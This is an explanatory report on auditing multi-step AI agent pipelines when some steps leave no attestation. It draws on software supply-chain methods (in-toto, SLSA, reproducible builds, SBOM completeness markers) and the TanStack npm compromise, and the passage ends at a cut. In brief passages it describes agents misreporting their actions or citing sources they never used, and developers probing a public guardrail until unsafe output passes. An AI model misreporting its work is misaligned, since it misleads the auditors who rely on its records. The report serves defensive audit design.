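# Composing trust across multi-step AI agent pipelines when some steps cannot be attested

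## Agent pipelines and the evidence each step can leave

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it look things up, run code, send messages or spend money. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that enterprises in finance and health care already run agents that take many such steps in a row and cross organisational boundaries. One firm's agent may query another firm's price service, hand the prices to a model on a third firm's servers, and wait for a person to correct the model's draft before it pays for anything. An auditor reviewing the outcome a month later has to decide how far to trust it, when some steps have left evidence the auditor can check and others are supported only by the word of whoever ran them.

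Steps that lack evidence create two problems. First, the audit trail (the linked records that someone who was absent can use to reconstruct and check a run) has to handle those steps. Second, the auditor has to judge a result that depends on them. The auditor can rate the result no higher than its weakest step, estimate a probability, or limit what the unverified steps could have affected.

### The parts of an agent

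A model only takes in text and produces text. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), Hugging Face's glossary for developers, notes that a model has no memory between calls and can express the intent to use a tool but cannot use it. The model produces a structured request, such as one for a web search with certain search terms. The request, its execution and its result together make up a tool call. The harness is the program that calls the model, runs the tools it requests, feeds the results back and determines when to stop.

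Some people use "harness" to mean everything except the model, while others also exclude the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from. The harness usually also writes the log, which matters to an auditor because the main record of what an agent did then comes from the same program that did it.

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent calls to handle part of a task. It has its own model, reasons independently, and can use tools or call further sub-agents. The calling agent doesn't need to know how it works inside. In the caller's log, a sub-agent can look identical to a simple tool, since both appear as a request and a response. An auditor reading that log may therefore be unable to tell whether an answer came from a single database lookup or from forty steps run by a company the auditor doesn't know.

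A pipeline is the graph of tool calls, model calls, human edits and actions that leads to a final output or action. It is a graph because one result can feed several later steps. An output's provenance is the record of which inputs, steps and parties produced it.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

Most of the evidence a step can leave comes from a few cryptographic tools, and each proves something narrower than people tend to assume.

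A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The US standards agency NIST requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen hash, or two inputs with the same hash. If an auditor recorded a file's hash last month and the file has the same hash today, the file has not changed. The auditor cannot tell from the hash who wrote the file.

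A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's glossary entry for *digital signature*, a signature authenticates the origin of data, protects its integrity, and keeps the signer from later denying having signed it. In NIST's wording, a third party can verify that the data came from whoever possessed the private key. The mathematics shows only that the signer had the key, so a thief with the key can produce equally valid signatures, and an honest keyholder can sign a mistake.

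In a hash chain, every log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. The party that holds the log can do this in moments with a computer, and the forgery can then be detected only if somebody else kept a copy of a recent hash. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes in a branching structure, so that about twenty hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry is present in a log of a million.

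A transparency log adds an operator who takes in signed statements from many parties and issues receipts. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) describe the general design in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. The log must be append-only, so that nobody can modify, delete or reorder statements, and it must not equivocate, which means that everyone with access sees the same sequence. A receipt is a signed proof that a statement is in the log, and its holder can check it offline. It proves that a given party put a given statement on record, but the statement may still be false. According to the IETF text, transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers" and only holds them accountable.

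### Trusted hardware and remote attestation

None of these tools shows what program produced the data. That requires trusted hardware, also known as a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a machine that runs code in isolation from the rest of the machine and from its owner. Remote attestation is a procedure that uses this hardware to give someone elsewhere evidence that a particular program ran.

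*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who offers an agent to the public and claims that a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's work for unsafe or false content, checks every response. Users can't see whether it does, so the developer loads a public program *f*, which contains the guardrail, into the protected area, and the hardware computes a hash *m* of the program, called its "measurement". When a user sends input *x* and gets response *r*, the program computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). The hardware then signs a document containing *m* and *d* with a key that the developer cannot reach. The user computes *m* independently from the published source code, computes *d* from the messages, and checks the signature against the hardware platform's certificate. If both hashes match and the signature is valid,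 that exact program handled that input and produced that response.

Jin and colleagues tested the design by changing a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, corrupting the signed document in a hundred, and swapping the response in another hundred. Verification caught every attempt. The protection slowed the guardrail and the responses by 25 to 38 percent, and the larger machine it needed cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one ($0.192 against $0.0104). The slowdown and added cost are tolerable for some uses, but hardly for every step of every agent.

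Someone still has to vouch for the hardware. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines an attester that produces evidence about itself, a verifier that appraises the evidence, and a relying party that bases a decision on the result. The verifier typically relies on an endorser, usually the manufacturer, for assurance that the device measures and signs correctly. In the guardrail experiment the endorser was Amazon, whose cloud ran the protected area, so a user who distrusts Amazon gains little from the signature.

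Besides the hardware meaning of "attestation", the IETF's log architecture quotes a second standard meaning, in which an attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that something fulfils specified requirements. An inspector can make such a statement on paper. A definition for agent pipelines has to cover both meanings, so an attestation here is a signed statement by a named party about an artifact, a step, or the environment in which the step ran. A step is unattested if there is no attestation for it that the person checking is willing to rely on. The same step can therefore count as attested for a company's finance department and unattested for its insurer. This follows from the distinction Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues draw between trustworthiness, which is a quality of a system, and trust, which is a choice somebody makes about it.

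### Five questions about a step

When people ask whether they can trust a step, they may be asking who did it, whether anyone has changed the record of it, what software ran, who authorised it, or whether the result is correct. Attestation can help with all of these except correctness, but a given attestation often helps with only one.

Attributing an action to an agent is harder than attributing one to a person. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identity of the model (its trained weights), the agent (those weights with a particular set of instructions and tools), and the workload (the process currently running on a particular machine). Industry has mature ways of issuing credentials to workloads, but they note that such a credential only authenticates a recognised process and doesn't show what that process will do. According to figures they cite, 45.6 percent of organisations still run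 agents on shared keys, where a valid signature can only narrow the signer down to a group.

Hashes, signatures and chains protect a log entry from changes after it is written, whether or not the entry is true. An unchanged log can also be missing entries, so auditors look for a record that someone else kept.

Remote attestation is the direct evidence of what software ran, but it covers only the measured program. In the guardrail system, that program is the guardrail and the code around it. The developer's agent enters afterwards as a secret input because developers want to keep their instructions private. The language models run elsewhere, behind other companies' interfaces. The measured code determines which interfaces it calls and how, but Jin and colleagues leave it to the person verifying to decide whether to trust the models' responses.

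Authorisation is separate from identity, since a correctly identified agent may still exceed its mandate. The evidence for it is usually a token that traces permission back to a person or organisation. Each time an agent passes its authority to another, the permissions should narrow. OAuth 2.0, the common standard for such tokens, handles a single handover well. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of handovers, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, excludes identity by design.

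Even a flawless attestation that a guardrail ran does not show that its judgments were correct. The content-safety guardrail in Jin and colleagues' experiments caught 54 percent of the unsafe material in the test data, and 41 percent of what it flagged was harmless. Because the guardrail's code has to be public, a dishonest developer can also keep testing answers against it until bad ones get through. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the method as proof of safety.

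For a very simple program, such as one that adds up a column of figures, attestation that it ran on those figures seems as good as knowing the total. But the figures themselves may be wrong, and few steps in an agent pipeline are this simple. A reviewer's signed statement that the result is correct adds little, because the signature proves only that the reviewer made the statement. Establishing correctness requires other work, such as recalculating the result, consulting a second source, or checking the actual state of the world.

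### What agent systems record at present

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do and proposes two scales that are useful for reading an agent's log.

One scale classifies links in the record by how they came to be known. The harness records an *instrumented* link as it runs, such as which file a call used or which tool produced an output. An *inferred* link is a later judgement by a person or a model. A *declared* link is the agent's own report, such as a citation it attached to a claim. A fourth value, *derived*, applies only to links computed from the finished graph. Declared links are the weakest, because a model can cite a passage it never used or act on one it never mentions. A model's written reasoning is weak evidence for the same reason, since it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

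Suppose a log shows that an agent read a web page and later sent an email. Both events are instrumented, but to establish that the page *caused* the email, for instance by supplying the recipient's address, someone has to rerun the step without the page or track the flow of data during the run. Wang and colleagues conclude that more detailed logging cannot establish causation, and that a team building an auditable agent should log at the level of steps and spend its money on the ability to replay runs. No log, however detailed, can show whether a page *supports* a claim.

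The other scale describes how well the record is protected after it is written. A trace may be only *logged*, *tamper-evident*, so that changes show, or *attested*. The survey found that the published descriptions of the agent systems it reviewed do not establish tamper-evident or attested traces for any of them. As described, these systems write to a log that the operator could edit, truncate or reorder, so the trace is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it. This is fine for debugging, where the people who read the log also made it.

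The finding is about what developers document, and some of the systems may do more than their papers report. Wang and colleagues gathered their corpus by following citations from fifteen starting works, and no second person checked the coding. They say that a system's absence from their tables is not evidence that it doesn't exist. Research outside the corpus does reach the higher tiers, though the technology is still young. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a prototype that signs a receipt for every tool call and stores the receipts in a Merkle tree. The prototype labels data by origin and has no function for signing the model's own prose or untrusted text from tools, so neither can pass for verified material. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports binding the record of an agent's action into hardware evidence and passing it through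 a standards-conformant verifier to get a signed verdict. This end-to-end trial also exposed a weakness in how the verifier's reference schemes establish that evidence is fresh and answers the current challenge.

The two scales are independent. If a model cites a supplier's web page as the reason for its choice and attested hardware protects the log, an auditor has excellent evidence that the model produced the citation, but no more evidence than before about whether the page supports the choice.

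### A purchase in five steps

For example, a company uses an agent to buy laptops. The company runs the harness on its own ordinary servers, and the harness logs every step.

| Step | What happens | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent asks an internal database how many laptops to buy and which suppliers the company has approved | The database's signature on its reply |
| 2 | The agent gets current prices from an outside tool | Only the harness's own entry |
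| 3 | Another company's hosted model writes a comparison of the offers | Only the harness's own entry |
| 4 | An employee edits the draft | A login record, and the text before and after |
| 5 | The agent places the order through a payment gateway | The gateway's own log |

The database query and the order leave fairly good evidence. The signature ties the reply to the database's key, although the list of approved suppliers could still be out of date. The gateway's log matters because an agent's account of its actions can differ from what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that says at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight. Checking that claim means looking for a reservation in the airline's database. The gateway's log similarly shows whether an order went through, for what amount and to whom, but not whether the supplier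 was a sensible choice.

The three steps in the middle lack attestation, and the reasons have little in common.

The price tool (step 2) doesn't sign its replies because its operator never built that in. The operator could add signing, which is an old technique that takes few resources. Until then, the harness (the software that runs the agent) can only record what it sends and receives. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the harness executes each tool call, hashes the input and output, and signs the pair with a key that the model cannot reach. This exposes a model that invents a tool call, but it helps an outside auditor much less. The same secret key makes and checks the signatures, so the company, or an auditor given the key, could forge any receipt. Even a public-key signature would prove only what the harness claims to have received. The encrypted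 connection to the tool assures the harness at the time that it has reached the right server, but ordinarily leaves nothing that would convince someone else later.

With the hosted model (step 3), the provider holds the evidence of which weights ran and on what machines, while the customer sees only a model name and an answer. The provider may publish a model card, a document describing the model's training and test results, but as Otsuka and colleagues note, nothing cryptographic connects the card to the model that answered. Some providers sign part of their output. Anthropic, for example, signs its models' reasoning text so that its own servers can recognise the text when a customer sends it back. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance methods for running models, classes this as integrity that the provider authenticates, and distinguishes it from provenance that a third party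 could verify. A provider could go further and run the model in attested hardware, but that is far more work than signing a price list, and the customer can't do it for the provider. The provider's service may also be a sub-agent that searched the web before writing, in which case the purchase has additional steps that the company's log doesn't show.

No vendor could make the employee's edit (step 4) attestable, because remote attestation measures programs and she made the changes herself. Her login device can still provide evidence. Devices that check a fingerprint or a PIN, one of the use cases that Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe, can attest to their own soundness, which gives a website reason to believe the right person logged in. She can also sign the finished text. Comparing the two versions shows that she removed a supplier, but not whether she had checked its prices or simply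 disliked the firm from earlier dealings.

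## How software supply chains attest a sequence of steps

Software developers faced the auditor's problem before agents existed. Before source code runs on a customer's computer, someone reviews it, one server compiles it, another tests it, and a third packages it for download. Different people and companies run these steps, and an attacker who controls any one step can change the product.

Even when each step is secured separately, an attacker can tamper with what passes between steps. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Linux Mint, a free operating system. Every package in its disk image was signed, but attackers broke into the project's web server and sent users to a modified image. No user's computer checked that the image was the one the developers had made, and within a couple of hours the attackers controlled about a hundred machines.

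### The layout and the links

The framework they built in response, also called in-toto (Latin for "as a whole"), uses two kinds of signed file. The project owner writes and signs a *layout* that names the steps in the supply chain. For each step, the layout lists the public keys of those who may sign for it, the number of signatures required, and rules for which files may go in and come out. The person or automated server that carries out a step then signs a *link*, which records the command, the hash of every input file (a "material") and output file (a "product"), and any error messages.

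The in-toto specification (2023) gives an example in which Alice writes a script, Bob packs it into an archive, and Carl installs it. Alice's layout has a writing step, which only her key may sign, and a packing step, which only Bob's key may sign. A MATCH rule requires the script Bob packs to be identical to the one Alice wrote, so if Alice's link records a hash starting with 2a0ffef5, Bob's link must list the same hash among his materials. Because Bob is sometimes careless, the layout also contains an *inspection*, a command that Carl's computer runs to unpack the archive and check the script inside.

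Before Carl installs anything, the verification program on his computer does the following:

1. It checks Alice's signature on the layout, using a public key that Carl already has.
2. It checks that the layout has not expired.
3. It collects the links for each step and discards any without a valid signature from an authorised key.
4. It counts the remaining links and compares the number with the step's threshold.
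5. It applies the rules on materials and products to all the steps.
6. It runs the inspections and applies the rules again, because an inspection can produce new files.

If any check fails, verification fails. In tests on a laptop, Torres-Arias and colleagues found that the checks added less than 0.6 seconds to an installation.

The threshold is for steps that need extra assurance. If Alice sets it to two for a testing step, two people have to run the tests independently and report the same result, so an attacker needs both of their keys to fake a pass.

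The file rules are easier to get wrong. In the 2019 paper's algorithm, verification fails as soon as a file breaks a MATCH rule. Under version 1.0 of the specification, the file stays in a queue for the next rule, and every list of rules ends with an implicit rule that allows everything left over. A swapped file can therefore pass unless the project owner adds a final rule that forbids all remaining files. The specification recommends this rule, but its example with Alice and Bob omits it.

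A link can also list the wrong files. According to in-toto's *Getting started* guide, the recording tool lists only the files that its user passes to it. The link therefore omits any other file the step reads, and it includes any file the user passes, even if the step never touches it. The command in a link is also weak evidence, because someone with a stolen key can easily forge it. For this reason, a mismatch with the layout produces only a warning.

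### A missing link

If a step has fewer valid links than its threshold, the 2019 algorithm stops with the error "Link metadata is missing!" If it allowed a partial pass instead, an attacker could skip a security test by deleting the evidence the test should have produced.

This strictness works because Carl hasn't installed the software yet and can decline to. In practice, some users will override the failure. Torres-Arias and colleagues expect someone setting up a throwaway test machine to ignore the warning, and someone running a server that handles payment cards to take it seriously. Users make that decision outside the framework, which keeps no record of it. The specification also leaves partial verification to adopters, who may write a layout that covers only some steps.

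If a step cannot sign anything, the project owner can leave it out of the layout and let its output enter the next step without a matching rule. Verification then succeeds, and the person verifying the software learns about the omission only by reading the layout. The in-toto specification acknowledges that an owner can write a layout with no code review and an untrusted build server, and that in-toto will verify it.

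Alternatively, another party can sign for the step. In the laptop purchase, the harness could sign a link for the price tool. The link would be valid and the number of links would be correct, but, as with a signed tool receipt, the evidence would depend on the harness reporting accurately. A passing result would not show whether the step signed for itself or another party signed for it.

In in-toto, an attacker who steals enough keys for one step can fake that step's results but not the others', while an attacker with the project owner's key can rewrite the whole layout. Torres-Arias and colleagues studied 30 supply chain attacks from 2010 to 2019 and judged that in-toto would have stopped 83 to 100 percent of them, depending on which of three deployments the victim had used. Twenty-three of the attacks involved no stolen keys. All three deployments would have detected two of the other seven.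 They differed on the remaining five, mostly because the weakest deployment used no thresholds. The designers were assessing their own system against attacks they already knew about, so the study is better evidence for using thresholds than for the exact percentages.

### SLSA's levels for a single build

in-toto leaves it to the project owner to decide what counts as good evidence. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), is an industry specification that sets fixed grades. It recommends in-toto's format for the signed statements, and its main scale grades how a package was built.

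SLSA assumes a build platform that many customers share. A customer chooses the source code and the commands. The platform's control plane, which customers cannot alter, starts the build and, from Level 2 upward, writes the provenance.

| Build level | Requirement | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be unsigned and incomplete | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
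| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

Anyone can forge Level 1 provenance. Forging it at Level 2 takes a deliberate attack, which may still be easy, and at Level 3 it requires exploiting a weakness that most attackers couldn't exploit. Under Level 3's isolation rules, one build must not be able to alter another running at the same time, leave behind anything that affects a later one, or put false entries into a cache, the store of files that builds share to save time.

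A package's level does not depend on the levels of its dependencies, the other packages that went into it, so a Level 3 program can contain Level 0 libraries. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* page explains that if every dependency needed the same level, no project could reach Level 3 until all its direct and indirect dependencies had. Work would have to start with the most indirect dependencies, which SLSA considers the least risky, and any project that fell behind would hold back every project that used it. With independent levels, projects can improve in parallel and start where the risk is greatest. The page says this lesson came from introducing other security controls at Google.

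This is a good argument about how to get people to adopt a standard, but it doesn't make the libraries any safer for users who run them. Under SLSA, people are expected to combine the levels when they judge a whole supply chain, but version 1.2 defines no single level for a package together with its dependencies.

### Verification summaries

SLSA offers a Verification Summary Attestation. A verifier whom the user trusts checks a package and its evidence against a stated policy, then signs a short result. The user doesn't have to collect and check all the underlying statements, and the producer can keep the details of its build process confidential.

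The summary reports the package and its dependencies in separate fields. In SLSA's example, the package passed at Build Level 3. Of its dependencies, five reached Level 3, seven Level 2 and one Level 1. A user shown only the lowest level would not know that twelve dependencies did better, and one shown only the package's level might not suspect that any dependency was weak.

The format also distinguishes an empty dependency field from a missing one. An empty field means the package has no dependencies, while a missing field means the verifier makes no claim about them. An auditor who reads a missing field as "none" is assuming without evidence that the package has no dependencies.

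But the counts don't show which dependency is at Level 1 or what it does, and a library that draws icons counts the same as one that handles passwords. They can also be too low, because the verifier finds dependencies through the build's provenance, and even at Level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort to list them there. If a similar summary of the laptop purchase counted three steps at zero, the auditor would know how many steps lacked evidence, but not that one of them supplied the prices.

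### The TanStack compromise

An attack on 11 May 2026 showed that a malicious package can carry a valid signature. The target was TanStack, an open-source project that publishes JavaScript packages through npm, the language's main registry. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. One of the packages gets more than 12 million downloads a week. The malware stole credentials and spread to roughly 170 packages from several organisations. It also affected the monitoring company Grafana Labs, whose *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reported that the damage stayed within the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

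All 84 versions carried valid provenance that correctly named the repository, build platform and release procedure. The attacker had not forged it or stolen a maintainer's password. Code from outside the project ran with too many privileges in its automated build system and contaminated a cache that the release process later used. The attacker's code then ran inside the release process, obtained the process's credential, and published the packages under TanStack's name.

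Commentators disagreed about which SLSA level this provenance met. The security company StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, described it as valid Build Level 3 provenance. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), a bulletin from the security training organisation SANS, called the attack the first documented case of npm malware with valid Level 3 provenance. SLSA's own analysis instead puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, and argues that a platform that met Level 3 would have blocked this attack.

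SLSA has an interest in defending its top grade, but the text of the specification supports its position. Level 3 forbids a build from contaminating another build's cache or reaching the platform's signing secrets, and the attacker did both. The provenance names a build platform, but the user has to find out separately what that platform guarantees. A user who doesn't can easily mistake a Level 2 signature for a Level 3 one, because neither contains a level and both verify in the same way.

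StepSecurity and SLSA agree on the more important point, that provenance identifies the process that produced a package but cannot show that the process behaved as its owners intended. Many security guides advise users to accept packages only from the expected builder, but these packages did come from it, so stricter provenance checks would not have helped.

Level 3 would also have left some risks in place. A Level 3 platform builds whatever source code it gets, including malicious code that a maintainer has approved, which is why SLSA now has a separate Source Track for evidence about how code was reviewed. On GitHub, developers usually reach Level 3 by calling a shared build procedure instead of writing their own, so they have to trust whoever controls it.

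The build system's operating log did contain a warning. Both runs that published the malicious packages ended with the status "failure", because a test caught a problem after the packages were out. That status was not in the signed statements, and nobody was comparing them with the log. SLSA's standard tools for users do not check the status either. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

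### Rebuilding as an independent check

Another way to check a build is to repeat it. A build is reproducible if the same inputs always produce bit-for-bit identical output. An outsider can then compile the published source code on a separate machine and compare hashes. A match shows that the original builder added nothing of its own. Rebuilding can therefore supply evidence for an unattested step afterwards, without help from whoever ran it.

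SLSA distinguishes reproducible builds from *verified* reproducible builds, whose results two or more independent platforms have confirmed. In the TanStack case, a rebuilder with its own clean systems would not have shared the contaminated cache. If the packages were reproducible, its output would have differed from the published versions. But users would have had to wait for the comparison before installing, and the attacker needed only six minutes to publish.

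Some software communities now rebuild packages routinely. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, runs a service that monitors the official packages of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and tries to reproduce them. Debian (2026) wants every package in its "testing" branch, from which the next release comes, to be reproducible, and asks maintainers who can't meet this goal to apply for an exception. In IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps, two out of three apps are reproducible, according to Reproducible Builds. These communities still have exceptions even though they control their build tools and have worked on the problem for years.

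Rebuilders also have to be independent of one another. According to SLSA, if they all run the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can compromise all of them at once. In *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released (also, debian:sid container userland 100% reproducible)*, kpcyrd (2026) describes a practical version of this problem in a tool for checking Debian systems. The tool can now query several rebuilders, but kpcyrd was doubtful about a score for the number of parties who had reproduced a package. The first two addresses in the example configuration belong to the same Debian service, so counting addresses would have counted one party twice.

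Even a perfect rebuild does not stop other attacks. For example, if the source code is malicious, every honest rebuilder will produce the same malicious program. To use rebuilds, closed-source companies would also have to show their code to outsiders or pay for several separate build systems of their own.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

An in-toto layout for the laptop purchase would name the five steps, assign each a key, and require the prices used in the comparison to match the price tool's output. If every purchase followed this pattern, most of the method would carry over.

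An agent, however, chooses its steps as it runs. If the price tool returns an error, the agent may try two others. If the company has approved only one supplier, it may skip the comparison. A strict layout would reject these reasonable purchases, and a layout loose enough to permit them would also permit much else. SLSA has the same difficulty. Even Level 1 requires producers to follow a consistent build process so that others know what a correct build looks like, and nobody can describe a correct agent run in the same detail.

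A company could specify only the points every run must pass through. Its layout might require a signed reply from the supplier database at the start and the employee's signature on the final order, with a rule that the gateway must receive exactly the file she signed. The layout would not restrict what the agent does in between. This protects the order from changes after she signs, but leaves the steps that shaped her decision as poorly documented as before.

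in-toto also lets a trusted party define part of a supply chain later, in a *sublayout*. The verification program checks the steps inside it, then presents the whole group to the main layout as if it were one step, with the first step's inputs and the last step's outputs. That is a natural way to describe a sub-agent, whose caller doesn't know how it works. The trouble is that the sub-agent's operator would write the sublayout. If the operator writes it after the run, it can fit whatever happened. It constrains the sub-agent only if the operator signs it beforehand, and then the sub-agent loses some of the freedom that made it useful.

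The rule that matches outputs to inputs transfers better, because an auditor can apply it to any graph of steps after the run, with or without a layout. If the hash of the prices the tool returned differs from the hash of the prices the hosted model received, the data changed in between. The change may be innocent, since a harness may shorten or reformat a reply before passing it on. For the check to be useful, the harness has to record any such change as a separate step, with both hashes.

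Only some steps can be checked by repeating them. A database query gives the same answer if the database keeps its old state, but a price tool may quote a new price tomorrow. A hosted model may write a different comparison from the same prompt, so a different text on the second run is no sign of tampering, and a threshold that requires two identical answers could fail even when both providers are honest. Re-running a model call can still produce statistical evidence, though it is much weaker than a matching hash. The employee cannot repeat her edit independently because she has already seen the draft.

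Level 3's isolation rules carry over, and they matter more for agents than for builds. An agent reads web pages and messages from strangers that can influence what it does next, much as outside code influenced TanStack's build system. The key that signs the log therefore has to stay where neither the model nor its tools can reach it. The rule against carrying state from one run to the next is harder to satisfy, because many agents keep notes between runs on purpose. A purchase in June may depend on something the agent saved in May, and the log of the June run will not show that connection unless the harness records the saved notes as an input.

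The timing also differs. Carl verifies before he installs, while the auditor arrives a month after the company has paid for the laptops. The in-toto specification also describes how someone in the middle of a supply chain can verify their inputs before an expensive or dangerous step, and the company could do the same before the gateway pays. But three of the five steps can't supply their own link, so a strict check would block every purchase. The auditor can't block a purchase that has already been made, and needs a record that shows which evidence is missing and still lets them judge the rest.

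## How bills of materials state what is unknown

Software suppliers already exchange software bills of materials (SBOMs), which have a place to record what is unknown. An SBOM is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with each one's version, producer, and dependencies. A bank that hears of a flaw in a common library can search its SBOMs for that library instead of asking every supplier.

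An SBOM is an inventory of a system's parts, and it stays the same however often the system runs. In the laptop purchase, it would show that the agent could call a certain price tool, but only a record of events would show whether the agent called it that day.

### Unknown, withheld and absent

SLSA's verification summaries distinguish "no dependencies" from "no claim", but a blank in an inventory can also mean that the author knows the dependencies and prefers not to reveal them. If there are no dependencies, an auditor has nothing more to do. If the author doesn't know them, the auditor has to look elsewhere, and if the author is withholding them, the auditor can ask for them.

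In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from a dozen other countries say that SBOM authors who leave out required information should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. The 2021 edition had a single category of "known unknowns", which organisations found unclear. Authors should mark a component's version as unknown if the producer gives none, and its hash as unknown if they don't have access to the program file. Recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data. The guidance creates no new legal duty.

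CISA's 2024 framing document distinguishes between unknown attributes, redacted components and unknown dependencies. Unknown dependencies are usually the most serious for an auditor because they could include any number of components, whereas a missing version number only leaves one known component poorly described.

The two widely used SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, handle missing knowledge differently. In CycloneDX, an author can attach a "composition", a statement of completeness, to any part of the inventory. It takes one of five values: complete, incomplete, incomplete for first-party parts only, incomplete for third-party parts only, or unknown. "Incomplete" means the author knows that something is missing, and "unknown" means the author can't tell whether anything is. CycloneDX's *Component Compositions* explains that the statement can cover the list of components, the dependencies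 between them, or both. In one of CycloneDX's examples, the author lists library A as an application's only dependency and marks the application's dependencies complete, but marks library A's own dependencies unknown. A reader learns that the application directly needs only library A, but not what library A needs.

SPDX has the value NONE for something that is absent and NOASSERTION for making no claim. In a copyright example from OMG, a standards consortium working on SPDX 3, NONE means that a file contains no copyright notice. NOASSERTION can mean that the author looked and couldn't decide, never looked, or is deliberately giving no information. An SPDX author who wants to follow CISA's rule therefore has to explain elsewhere whether the information is unknown or withheld. For dependencies, ISO/IEC's draft of SPDX 3.0 includes a separate vocabulary for how complete a set of relationships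 is.

SBOMs rarely include these markers. Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026), in *No Edges, No Verdict*, collected 78,612 SBOMs from public code and found completeness declarations in 0.10 percent of the CycloneDX documents. Readers of the rest have to decide whether something missing from the SBOM is also absent from the software.

Guessing wrong about missing information can hide serious flaws. Some security tools use an SBOM's dependency graph to filter warnings. If the graph shows no path from the application to a vulnerable component, the tool treats the component as unreachable. Many SBOMs leave most of their components unconnected, and for the median document of this kind the rule would discard 96.4 percent of the components. Zięba-Kozarzewski also tried the rule on 18 SBOMs containing 14 confirmed instances of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It suppressed five of them, including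 Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library. Treating a missing path as unknown brought all five back. The test is small and illustrative, but the same mistake is easy to make with any incomplete record.

CISA wants SBOMs to be good enough that if a newly reported flaw affects a component the SBOM doesn't list, the recipient can conclude that the software is safe from it. That conclusion is sound if the list is complete, so the 2026 edition asks for indirect dependencies too, where the 2021 edition asked only for top-level ones.

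### How complete the lists are

People who write bills of materials can mark only the gaps they know about, and most use an automatic generator. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three popular generators on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. For each project, the study created a fresh lockfile, in which the package manager records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, and measured what share of the lockfile's packages each generator listed.

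| Generator | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

The JavaScript figures are low partly because Syft and Trivy leave out many packages that only developers need, such as testing tools, while the lockfile includes them. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished product uses and none of the 4,930 development packages. This is a defensible inventory of the product, although attackers have also targeted development packages. But Syft is inconsistent, and lists both kinds in projects that use either of two other package managers. Prado and colleagues want a standard field that records the scope of each component, so that readers can see what a generator left out on purpose.

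A worse failure occurs when a project has no lockfile, which is common for libraries. Syft and Trivy then produce an empty SBOM without an error or warning. The tools found no information about dependencies, but a reader could easily conclude that the software has none. On Rust projects without a lockfile, cdxgen reads only the developers' list of requirements, and its coverage falls to 3.2 percent.

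cdxgen does record how it learned of each component. A component from a lockfile gets a confidence of 1.0, one from the developers' list 0.7, and one guessed from a file name 0.25. The idea resembles the scale by which Wang and colleagues separate recorded links in an agent's log from inferred ones, and Prado and colleagues recommend that all generators adopt something like it.

*Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) compared four SBOM generators on 10,000 GitHub projects in ten languages, and checked accuracy on 200 projects each in Python, Java and JavaScript. The most accurate generator for Python, Microsoft's, found 66.4 percent of the true components, and only 44.4 percent of what it listed was correct. GitHub's own generator listed more Python components but got fewer of them right. On Go projects, 76.8 percent of the components appeared in both of these generators'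 SBOMs, but only 32.6 percent did when the versions also had to match.

GitHub's SBOMs lacked a version for 9,575 Python components, in 62 percent of cases because the developers had never specified one. No generator could have read the version from those developers' files, so "unknown" would have been the correct entry.

*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports better results, with Syft and Trivy matching the lockfiles completely. However, Prado and colleagues point out that this study excluded JavaScript because the tool versions it tested produced empty SBOMs for the language's main lockfile. Slightly newer versions produce partial ones. The exact percentages will become outdated because generators change quickly, but they are hard to reconcile with CISA's statement that recipients can now expect SBOM data to be accurate. That statement seems true for some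 languages and generators and clearly false for others.

An author's signature on an SBOM doesn't show that the SBOM is complete, since an author can sign an empty one. CISA treats accuracy and completeness as separate from the signature and says they need other checks. This will matter more from December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes SBOMs compulsory for software products on the European market.

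### Bills of materials for AI

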